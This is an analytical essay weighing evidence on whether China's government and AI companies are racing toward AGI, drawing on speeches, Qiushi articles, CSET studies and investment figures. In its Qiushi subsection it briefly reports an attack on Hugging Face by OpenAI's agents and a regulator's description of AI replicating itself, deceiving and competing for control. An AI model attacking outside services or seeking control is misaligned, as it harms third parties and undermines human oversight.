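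Costigan's reading fits the documents better than either of the others. She thinks Beijing accepts general AI as a worthwhile subject for researchers but doesn't want to stake the country's future on it. This explains why the planners give general AI an institute, a national laboratory and a line in the five-year plan, but set provincial officials numerical targets for adoption. These documents are enough to say that the Chinese state supports some research toward AGI, but anyone who says so should add that its published plans focus much more on putting AI to use.

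## Reading statements by Chinese leaders and company heads

Policy documents rarely give the reasons for a policy, so people arguing over whether China is racing toward AGI often quote Chinese leaders and company heads. A quotation is evidence of an intention only if the speaker would have been less likely to say it without that intention. A founder who needs investors may talk about AGI whether or not he has a serious plan to build it, and a diplomat may promise cooperation whether or not her government intends to cooperate.

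A statement is easier to judge when the reader knows whom the speaker is addressing. Employees and Party officials have to act on what they hear, so a leader who misleads them about the goal gets the wrong work done. Misleading foreign guests doesn't have that drawback. It also helps to know what the speaker gains or gives up by making the statement. Anyone can praise safety or vow to lead the world and then do nothing, but a speaker who commits money, annoys supporters or admits a weakness has given something up. The best check is to compare the statement with what the speaker does later.

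### Xi at home and abroad

Xi Jinping's speeches at Politburo study sessions come closest to having the right audience, because he is addressing the people who would have to approve a race. Experts brief the leadership on a subject at these sessions, and two of them, in 2018 and April 2025, were about AI. Yu Xiaohui (2026), head of the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, summarised both in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the Party's theory journal, Qiushi. By his account, Xi called AI a major driver of a new technological and industrial revolution, and treated developing it faster as a strategic question because it would affect whether China could seize the opportunity.

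This language is urgent because it implies that China could miss its chance. Xi was also thinking about international power. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying in 2018 that AI would have a profound impact on the "international political and economic landscape". But neither statement identifies AGI as the goal, and neither do the phrases Johnson took from the readouts. Yu moves straight from Xi's words to the need to lead in industrial applications, though that might be expected of an official who works on industrial policy.

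A study session on a subject doesn't make it the leadership's top priority either. *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition* (Manoj 2026) reports that the Politburo's 24th session, in January 2026, was about future industries. Xi's actions are more informative. He likes to invoke "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons and a space programme, but ChinaTalk found in early 2025 that he had not followed this with a concerted push for AGI.

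In July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that people who doubt the race claim could easily quote. He said AI should stay under human control, as Mint (2026) reported, and that its development should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to a Xinhua commentary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). He gave up nothing by saying this. China trails the United States in AI, so it has an obvious interest in objecting to one country developing AI alone. In the same speech he urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint took as a jab at the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. If the United States dropped that ban, Chinese companies would find it easier to catch up.

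Xi's promises to developing countries are easier to check. A commentary on Qiushi's website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), lists 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If China keeps these promises, that will be good evidence that it wants influence in the developing world, but it could keep them at little expense while also racing toward AGI.

That commentary takes its title from a line in the speech where Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily. People who believe China is racing and people who doubt it can each quote the half that suits them. The commentator insists on both, writing that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. He explains speed in terms of independent innovation, strong industry and practical uses, such as robots on production lines. His examples of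 risk are biased algorithms, narrowed information and misuse of data. He doesn't discuss machines that outthink people in explaining either speed or risk.

One way to test a message meant for foreigners is to compare it with what the same government tells its own people. On 17 August 2026, the People's Daily ran two matching columns on its front page, one on AI in China and one on AI in the world. The domestic column was about Xi's wish for the "healthy and orderly development" of Chinese AI, according to China Media Project (2026). If it had urged Chinese readers to race, the message to foreigners would be hard to believe. The comparison is therefore evidence against the race claim, but only weak evidence, because the editors know that foreign governments read the People's Daily too.

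### The vice premier and the security minister

Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Skeptic offers this as proof that China lacks a racing mentality, and the Believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to keep Americans calm. The Believer's objection is reasonable, because the remark committed Ding to nothing and rejecting "unrestrained" competition still allows a great deal of competition. Ding's statements deserve attention because he would probably help to run a national AGI programme if there were one, but he would also have good reason to hide it.

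Xi said something similar in October 2026 while visiting Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. He praised the region's computing industry but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, in which rivals exhaust each other for little gain. Local officials usually want more data centres and may not have welcomed this warning, so it is better evidence of restraint than Ding's remark. But it fits either a thrifty government or one preparing to pool its resources, because a leader who wanted to concentrate chips on one AGI project would also tell the provinces to stop scattering them. A week earlier, the Party and the cabinet had called for an integrated national computing network, as Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* notes.

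Statements by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, give the opposite impression. In an article in state media on 13 September 2026, he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and, in Mint's summary, the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. In April, he had argued in Qiushi that military AI was becoming a key front in that rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

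Chen's claims deserve the same suspicion as Ding's. A security minister's job is to find threats, and his ministry becomes more important when people believe in them. In September he warned of threats to Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited AI. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

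For the leadership version of the race claim, Chen's remarks are good evidence that at least one senior official sees AI as a contest with America, and Xi's study sessions are some evidence of urgency. Neither man is reported to have called AGI the goal. A speaker who quotes Chen should therefore say that China's security minister regards AI as a field of great-power rivalry, a claim that is defensible and still alarming.

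### What an article in Qiushi is worth

Articles in Qiushi vary in authority, though foreign reports often treat them all as the voice of the Party. Manoj describes a 2026 issue that opened with an extract from a Xi speech but also included signed articles by other people, one of whom was quite critical of the state of China's basic research. An extract from Xi can bind officials, while a signed article by a scholar shows which arguments the Party is willing to put before its members and is weaker evidence of what the leadership has decided.

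Yu writes in his May article that AI is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" (自主进化). As evidence, he cites ordinary improvements in the best models, which now get updates every few weeks instead of every few months, have grown from millions of parameters to trillions, and run and train better. He concludes that leading Chinese companies can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two of these update cycles. This is an ambitious claim about China's ability to catch up, but it isn't a plan for AI that builds its own successors, as "self-evolution" might suggest.

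The journal's own staff can sound more ambitious than its outside contributors. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, report on a survey by Qiushi's economics editors and the research institute CCID, and place China in the first tier of AI powers, at a "critical window". Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, writes that people do not really want AI to be another "mind" independent of humans, and that mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgments. He thinks global competition is shifting from the size of models to their practical use, where China is strong. Yang was one of three scholars whom the journal Red Flag Manuscript had invited to give their views, so doubters shouldn't present his opinion as Beijing's, though it would rule out a race to superintelligence if it were Party policy.

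By July, an article on Qiushi's website was treating the danger from AI more seriously. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), Zhong Yan discussed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes human control entirely and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated, and wrote that more and more people regard the risk as real. He still concluded that the answer was certainly not to stop developing AI. He blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach, a criticism that suits a Party website.

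On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, Qiushi published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. English speakers normally use that phrase for AI that improves itself faster and faster. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is less definite, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only an "intelligence burst". Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

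Observers can reasonably disagree about whether this was a change in policy. The journal's standing and Sheehan's judgment suggest that it mattered. But jacquesthibs notes that some may read the piece as the journal's own view, and that the piece doesn't call for AI development to slow down. The timing doesn't clearly support either side, since an article published just before a summit may be meant to prepare officials for a new policy or to impress the visitors.

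The warning also had precedents. In its AI safety framework for 2025, China's internet regulator described sudden leaps in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. Mint reports that the 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. With Zhong's commentary in between, the November article looks more like the next step in a trend than a sudden reversal. A Politburo readout repeating the warning, or a rule requiring laboratories to stop at some level of capability, would be much stronger evidence of a new policy.

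ChinaTalk's Believer argues that a warning about superintelligence is evidence for a race, because people who fear transformative AI must first believe that it is possible. If China's leaders came to share the article's view, they would have a reason, perhaps a new one, to hold back, but they would also have a reason to build superintelligence before the Americans do. The article therefore makes it somewhat more likely that Beijing takes superintelligence seriously, but it does not show whether Beijing would race or hold back.

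### Reassurance deserves the same suspicion

Other Chinese statements about safety also serve several purposes. In 2025 China set up an AI safety association, CnAISDA, that could represent it among foreign safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority was innovation and economic growth. But the association was also a victory for Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. A government can use such experts for diplomacy and still be influenced by them. Sheehan (2024) found that Beijing's concern about safety was rising but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

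The computer scientist Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has recommended restraint as strongly as anyone. He told a People's Daily (2026) commentator that it would be better to slow down slightly and build a solid foundation for safety than to rush into disaster. However, he placed the duty to prevent blind development of superintelligence especially on developed countries with advanced technology, and his interviewer complained that some of those countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor. The Party's newspaper could therefore print his advice without suggesting that China should follow it. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's own. Zeng may be sincere, but his interview is poor evidence that Beijing would accept a slowdown.

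Chinese leaders present open models as a gift to the world. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, sees them as a way to bring foreign developers and poorer countries under China's influence, and compares this to Mao's tactic of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Even if Di is right, seeking dominance through wide adoption is different from trying to build AGI first.

American reports of Chinese promises need checking as well. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese account of the talks is brief and adds few details. Until Beijing confirms the terms or acts on them, a careful speaker would say that Trump reported an agreement.

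### What the founders say

Chinese company heads are much more explicit about AGI than officials are. ChinaTalk quotes Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, on "AGI-related research around superintelligence and superalignment" with an "aim to lead the world". Superalignment means keeping control of AI that is smarter than people. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Red Army's 1934–35 retreat, which became the Communist Party's founding legend. Such language attracts recruits and investors, and Yan's comparison also flatters the Party, so it can't all be taken at face value.

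Liang Wenfeng's statement that AGI was DeepSeek's destination is stronger evidence than the same words from a founder in the middle of a funding round, because he had less to gain from saying it. As of early 2025, his own investment firm provided all of DeepSeek's funding, and he complained that Chinese venture capitalists wanted quick returns and wouldn't support real innovation. He may have hoped for outside money later, but he wasn't telling those investors what they wanted to hear.

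In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further than in his earlier statements, telling the company's annual cloud conference that AGI would be only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was ASI that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect. Alibaba sells computing power, so it benefits when customers expect models to keep growing. But Wu had also committed Alibaba to the largest investment in AI infrastructure that a private Chinese firm had ever made, so his interest in advanced AI is hard to dismiss as talk. His speech is also an exception to jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in ASI.

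People who doubt that China is racing toward AGI often quote Baidu's Robin Li, who has said that we "don't know how to achieve that level of intelligence yet". Li also has a commercial interest, because Baidu makes money from applications, and a company without the strongest model benefits if customers think the differences at the frontier don't matter much. More importantly, he was talking about whether AGI is near, and a person can think it is distant and still try to build it. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee gave doubters better evidence when his company, 01.AI, backed away from building foundation models, the large general models on which other products rely. That decision was expensive, and it shows that at least one well-known founder left the contest.

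### Whether they mean the same thing by AGI

ChinaTalk calls someone "AGI-pilled" if they believe that AI will likely surpass people in essentially all cognitive work within years rather than decades, and that this justifies enormous investment now. It counts OpenAI and Anthropic as AGI-pilled. A Chinese founder can share these companies' goal of building AGI without agreeing with them about when it will arrive.

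In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next, where leading researchers from rival companies talked to each other. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the company originally aimed to make machines think at least a little like humans. He called AGI "very long-term" work that would not bring quick wins, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). That is different from expecting a sudden breakthrough to decide which country dominates.

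Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the meeting that delivering existing products used up the vast majority of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought that Chinese researchers preferred safer problems. He said they quickly mastered methods that others had proven but were reluctant to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knew what would succeed. Both men admitted weaknesses in front of competitors, which makes their remarks fairly credible, although complaints about scarce chips and timid investors can also be a way of asking for more support.

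Lin's and Yao's remarks suggest that, at the start of 2026, even companies that talked about AGI spent much of their effort on other things. The remarks don't show that the founders were insincere, because a laboratory that wants AGI but has customers to serve and too few chips would look the same from outside as one that cares mostly about customers.

The researchers' language changed during the year. In July, Tang told employees that Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.AI, would spend the next two years on what he called the "Touch High Project", an effort to build AI that can improve itself. He said this to the people who would have to do the work, so it is better evidence of a plan than any of his public interviews. The project is also close to what worries American researchers. Mint reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concern about self-improving AI.

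Tang also promised "extreme safety governance" for the project, including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. That promise needs checking as much as the ambition does. Since Zhipu is now listed, its accounts may eventually show whether it spent the money.

According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In American debates the term often suggests a runaway process that leads to superintelligence. The Tencent scientist may only mean that models can help engineers build better ones, which would still speed up progress. Some engineers at top Chinese laboratories told Mint that they considered an existential threat distant. Zilan Qian suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced.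 If so, Chinese researchers may become more alarmed as their own models improve.

Some of the people who use "AGI" in its most demanding sense are scornful of the current AI boom. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed institute BIGAI, has called the AI field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Zhu directs a programme to build AGI, but he thinks that large language models are overhyped, and he has a rival approach to promote. Without that context, his remark could be mistaken for evidence that a prominent scientist in the state system doesn't believe in AGI.

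By late 2026, it was fair to say that the heads of several Chinese companies wanted AGI in something like the American sense, and that at least one had set his staff to work on AI that improves itself. There was weaker evidence that they expected a sudden, decisive breakthrough, and it would be wrong to assume they did just because they used the same words as Americans.

### From a founder's aim to the state's

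Saying "China is building self-improving AI" because of Tang's project attributes one company's work to a whole country. The statement is true only in the sense that "America wants to colonise Mars" is true because Elon Musk wants to. It misleads listeners who take it to mean that the Chinese government has adopted Tang's goal, and people debating a government response are likely to take it that way.

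Liang's contacts with the leadership in early 2025 show how far apart the two goals can be. After DeepSeek's success, he met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. He and Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the report then promoted wide use of large models, "AI-enabled phones and computers", and AI+, which was already in the previous year's report. If Liang argued for a national AGI effort, he had no visible success. At the meeting with Xi, the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD.

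The usual reply is that Chinese companies can't be separated from the Party. There is a good deal of truth in this, and Zhipu is the strongest example. It focuses on state customers, and several state-led funds invested in it in March 2025. The Party can also ruin an executive who displeases it. Former premier Li Keqiang invited Alibaba founder Jack Ma to exclusive meetings in 2013 and praised him for creating jobs, but regulators later targeted Alibaba in their crackdown on technology companies.

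Ma's case shows that the Party has power over companies. It is also evidence that companies' aims can differ from the Party's, because a government wouldn't need to crack down on a company that was only carrying out its wishes. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sensibly describes Chinese companies as constrained and prodded by the state, but not fully driven or controlled by bureaucrats in Beijing. A founder might pursue AGI because the Party ordered him to, because it approves, or because it hasn't objected, and only an order would support the leadership version of the race claim.

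Another problem with the reply is that if every company head speaks for the Party, Robin Li's doubts are Party policy as much as Liang's ambitions are. Someone who attributes only the ambitious statements to Beijing is assuming that Beijing shares those ambitions.

Evidence that the state was directing companies toward AGI would have to show a request or an order from the state. The state has reportedly done something like this for a narrower goal. According to Mint, Beijing was alarmed in 2026 when Anthropic released Mythos, an AI system that can find security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match the technology. Zhipu said in August that it had done so. The report doesn't identify the officials or describe their instructions, but it is still better evidence of the government's intentions than any founder's speech.

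Beijing had an obvious reason to want Mythos's abilities regardless of its views on AGI, since a rival that can find flaws in Chinese software is a threat today. But the episode is evidence against the view that Chinese officials care only about applications and leave the frontier to ambitious founders. It also suggests how they might react if an American company announced something close to AGI. A similar report that officials had told companies to build AGI before the Americans do would be strong evidence for the leadership version.

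Doubters can make the same mistake in the other direction. Ding's dislike of unrestrained competition is weak evidence of how hard Zhipu is working, and a cautious sentence in Qiushi doesn't bind a laboratory until somebody enforces it. The founders' plans could matter a great deal to the rest of the world even if the Politburo never adopted them, because a private company that built self-improving AI would create many of the same dangers. A speaker worried about that can quote Tang and name Zhipu without making claims about what China's leaders intend.

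## Reading research output, investment and computing capacity

How people use scarce resources is often better evidence of their aims than what they say, because a scientist or a chip assigned to one project isn't available for another. But nearly everything an AGI project needs has other uses, which makes this evidence harder to apply to the race claim. Research on machine reasoning can improve a search engine, and a data centre that could train a frontier model can instead be used to recommend products to online shoppers. Before citing a figure, a speaker should ask how different it would be if China's leaders had no interest in AGI.

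### What 850 papers can show

The most systematic evidence on research comes from CSET, the Georgetown University centre. Its lead analyst, William Hannas, used to be the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China’s Advanced AI Research*, asked who in China was working toward general AI and how. They listed five theoretical paths:

- writing algorithms that imitate intelligent behaviour, as most AI companies do
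- reverse-engineering the human brain
- running something like evolution at high speed
- building an intelligence that doesn't resemble ours
- connecting human brains to computers

They then described about 30 Chinese organisations working on machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces.

These organisations were pursuing a broad goal. Hannas and colleagues rejected the term "AGI" as ambiguous and too closely tied to human-level intelligence. They used "general AI" to mean broadly capable AI that can work autonomously in new situations, even if it is less capable than a person. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that 通用人工智能 usually has this broader meaning. They also thought it unproductive to ask who would reach AGI first, so their study is a poor source for the claim that China is racing toward it.

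A follow-up, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, tested whether Chinese scientists who said they were working on general AI had published research to match. The researchers chose a dozen topics where they thought progress might lead to AGI, including memory, reasoning, robotics and artificial emotion. They searched databases in Chinese and English for papers from 2018 to 2022, had an expert help select the relevant ones, and then looked for more work by the same people. They collected 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors and concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

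The papers are good evidence that many Chinese scientists work on these problems, but they can't show how much China prioritises them. CSET left out thousands of papers on routine uses such as self-driving cars, drones and city surveillance, which far outnumbered the papers it wanted. It warned that its collection was "not meant to" represent Chinese AI research in general. It didn't assemble a similar collection for the United States or any other country, so we can't tell whether 850 papers is unusually many for a large scientific community.

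Calling research a "precursor" to AGI also doesn't establish that the scientist was pursuing AGI. Someone who teaches a robot to learn from a few examples may only want a better robot. In the collection, 61 papers discussed AGI in general terms. For the rest, the totals don't show whether the connection to AGI came from the scientist or from CSET's choice of topics. CSET was also encouraged to find the same leading scientists that its earlier research had identified, but it was bound to find many of them because it had searched for them by name.

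CSET's *Report on a Page China's Cognitive AI Research*, a one-page summary, makes a stronger claim than the full study. It describes China as moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", with scholars "working under a mandate". A list of publications can't show whether anybody ordered the work, so for evidence of a mandate the study relies mainly on the 2017 plan, which mentions general AI only in passing. A congressional aide who reads only the summary would miss the full study's caveats that scientists may keep strategic research secret, that outsiders can't reproduce the expert's selection, and that modelling human cognition may not be the quickest path to AGI.

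### The Wuhan project

CSET's 2025 report on Wuhan has better evidence of state support, because it describes institutions as well as papers. In 2021, Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a general AI platform for the city's industries. The next year, a group led by Peking University founded an institute there, with Zhu Songchun of BIGAI as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator is a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies and get early warning of problems. Its developers hope an AI that learns from the life of a real city will eventually become AGI.

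The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main research funder, called for related work in its 2025 guide to AGI research. One section is about "humanlike" learning, which suggests the foundation means AGI in the demanding sense. The guide is therefore good evidence that a national body supports AGI research.

CSET goes further, calling AGI China's "national goal" and saying that China and the United States are in a race to build it. Its endnote for the race claim cites DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's own study of the 850 papers, neither of which is a statement of government policy. Two months later, Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises companies on China, published *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), which found that China had not officially made AGI a national goal.

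CSET also expects Beijing to extend the Wuhan project to the rest of the country if it succeeds. That is reasonable, since China often tries out technology in one city first. But part of the evidence is a local institute's slogan about "serving the whole country", which any ambitious institute might use. By September 2024, the city's AI computing centre was serving about 300 companies, which is what we would expect if Wuhan mainly wanted to modernise its industry.

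Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how much it spends on AGI. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that no one has exact figures for Chinese research. He estimated that 30 to 40% of government spending on AGI might go to alternatives to large language models, but he based this on the number of funding items he had seen. One item can be worth a hundred times as much as another, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the money is divided.

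### Two large sums from 2025

In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's Believer treats this as proof of commitment. Every major ministry attended the launch, and the bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security.

The money averages 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) a year over five years. It includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investments in companies. The programme covers chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft. The Believer points out that the chairman named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority. A good part of the money may therefore go to data centres, but data centres spread across eight hubs are not a single AGI project.

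The Skeptic compares the $28 billion with the $100 billion a year that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, intended to spend. Both numbers were plans, and they measure different things because the $28 billion includes loans, which borrowers have to repay, and insurance, which pays out only if something goes wrong. If the bank lends a company money for a data centre, the company's capital spending may include the same money, so adding the two could count it twice.

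Alibaba's plan, announced in February 2025, is easier to interpret. The company promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) for cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than all its capital spending in the previous decade. That is about 127 billion yuan, or $17.5 billion, a year. ChinaTalk compares it with 2024 spending of $77.8 billion by Amazon, $75.6 billion by Microsoft and $52.6 billion by Google.

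A comparison with 2025 is fairer, since Alibaba's plan began that year, and it shows a wider gap. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* cites forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would spend an average of $94 billion each in 2025, more than five times Alibaba's yearly amount. The gap in AI spending was probably somewhat smaller, because the American figures cover all capital spending.

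Alibaba's chief executive says his goal is AGI, but the plan is equally consistent with a cloud company expecting to rent out more computers.

### How 2026 changed the picture

Chinese companies spent much more in 2026. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the financial year that ended in March, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank. The new figure is almost exactly a third of Alibaba's three-year plan. In May, Eddie Wu told analysts that Alibaba would probably "overshoot" the plan, Iris Deng reported in the South China Morning Post.

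ByteDance changed its plans faster. Early that month it raised its 2026 AI budget from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, partly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing total capital spending of up to $70 billion. It had spent about $25 billion in 2025. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars) adds that the figures were preliminary and could change every quarter.

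Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) gives the best estimate of the total. It projects that spending on AI infrastructure by China's large internet and telecoms companies will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports similar figures from the rating agency Moody's, with about $140 billion for leading Chinese technology companies and more than $785 billion for six American ones. The true gap may be smaller, because data centres cost much less to build in China.

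Whether Chinese technology companies are catching up with American ones in capital spending depends on the period measured. The investment bank Jefferies found that capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu grew by 105% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, while their American rivals' spending grew by 88%. Over the previous four quarters, Chinese spending grew by 30% and American spending by 76%. Both comparisons appear in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, and quoting only one of them will mislead people.

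Jefferies also explained that Tencent and Alibaba could earn back their spending by using AI chips to sell more advertising, recommend products that shoppers are more likely to buy, and cut their own development costs. ByteDance, according to Bloomberg's sources, wants to lead the Chinese market and challenge American companies abroad. These are good reasons to buy many chips, even for a company with no interest in AGI.

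The start-ups' plans are more specific evidence. Semafor reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Zhipu planned to spend the money from a stock listing in mainland China on its own AGI work. These plans link money and staff directly to AGI, so they strengthen the claim that some Chinese companies are pursuing it.

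But the start-ups have trouble paying for their ambitions. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". The STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and late November, which makes it harder to raise money by selling shares. The big companies that support many of the laboratories are short of cash too. Rhodium Group calculates that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

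Stan also reports that private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. That 23 to 1 ratio makes China look much further behind than Rhodium's figures do. The Chinese total must leave out most of what big companies spend on themselves, since ByteDance alone spent twice that amount that year. The total is therefore a poor measure of the whole country's effort, though a fair one of how hard it is for a start-up to find investors.

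The state could fill the start-ups' funding gap, but so far it has put more money into chips. RAND describes a state-led fund of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups, while ChinaTalk puts the third round of the national semiconductor fund at $47 billion. Rhodium expects that more aggressive state investment would still favour chips over frontier laboratories. The chip fund would help an eventual AGI project, but also Chinese carmakers, phone companies and the army.

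DeepSeek's shortage of money is some of the best resource evidence against the leadership version of the race claim. American export controls limit the chips DeepSeek can buy, but not the money Beijing can give it. A leadership that had ordered an urgent race to AGI would probably not leave the country's most famous laboratory unable to afford the largest models. But founders have reasons to exaggerate their need for money, DeepSeek may not want the state as an owner, and extra money is of limited use without chips to buy. Even so, the shortage is harder to reconcile with the leadership version than with the other two.

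### The ministry's thousand chips

People who doubt the race claim often cite the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's (MIIT) 2023 funding round, which included 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). According to MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业* (2023), the ministry would normally select no more than five organisations for each task. ChinaTalk's Skeptic calls the projects' "just 1,024 GPUs" a rounding error compared with American clusters of 100,000.

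In the original wording, the ministry asks for clusters of 不低于1024卡, "no fewer than 1,024 cards", so applicants could build larger ones. But the other targets in its task list suggest that it expected about that size. It wanted training chips capable of at least 500 trillion operations per second and clusters capable of more than 500,000 trillion, and 1,024 chips at the minimum speed would give 512,000 trillion. The Skeptic's comparison is therefore roughly right, though it sets a 2023 target against clusters from 2025.

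The list reads like a set of engineering goals: better connections between chips, lower power use, and software that can resume training within minutes of a breakdown. It shows that one ministry was willing to put the AGI label on modest projects. Companies were building their own data centres at the same time, so the list doesn't show that China's ambitions stopped at 1,024 chips.

MIIT's *关于组织开展2025年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), the notice for a later round of the scheme behind the 2023 competition, covers quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen, but not AGI. If the 2023 competition had been the start of an AGI programme, we might have expected a bigger one to follow. AI appears in a separate guide, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), whose title presents AI as a way to modernise industry. The guide's first task is to build a training chip with at least 90%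 of the performance of advanced international ones by 2027.

The main AI computing centre in Wuhan is small too. CSET gives its September 2024 capacity as 400 petaflops, or 400,000 trillion operations per second. If that figure uses the same measure as the ministry's, it equals about 800 of the chips on the ministry's list. But BIGAI's approach is supposed to need little data, and its researchers might not want 100,000 chips even if they could get them. So limited computing capacity is weaker evidence against their AGI ambitions than it would be against DeepSeek's.

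The Skeptic's statement that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips dates from early 2025, and Chinese companies' access to chips has changed since. Rhodium reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, supplied more AI chips in 2026, and that shipments of Nvidia's H200 began in August. Chinese companies also train models in data centres abroad, although in November Washington moved to stop them from renting Nvidia chips that way.

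China must therefore have much more computing power than it did in early 2025, but a spending total doesn't show how many chips are in one place or working on one model. ByteDance, for example, bought millions of Qualcomm chips to support its AI agents, so those chips will mostly answer customers' requests. Anyone who says in late 2026 that China has no cluster of 100,000 chips, or that it has several, needs a recent count of its largest clusters.

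### Too few chips or too little interest

American export controls make all this evidence harder to interpret, because low computing capacity may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest in AGI.

There is good evidence that the controls held companies back. According to Rhodium Group, Tencent's capital spending gradually fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba was better placed because it makes its own chips and has more access to data centres overseas. When supplies improved, the three big internet companies spent 95% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, according to Jefferies. RAND reports that Chinese companies have also stockpiled and smuggled chips. They clearly wanted more computing power than they could get, but they may have wanted it for advertising, chatbots, AGI or all three.

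The Skeptic replies that the million or more AI chips that China spread across small, underused sites in 2024 would have been enough, on paper, for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, and concludes that the real bottleneck is belief in AGI rather than chips.

A million assorted chips aren't equivalent to ten frontier clusters, though. RAND found in mid-2025 that Huawei's chips trailed Nvidia's in performance and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on them, partly because the software was immature. The million chips also had many owners. A start-up that believed in AGI couldn't simply take over an idle data centre in a distant province, so the wasted capacity is almost no evidence of what founders wanted.

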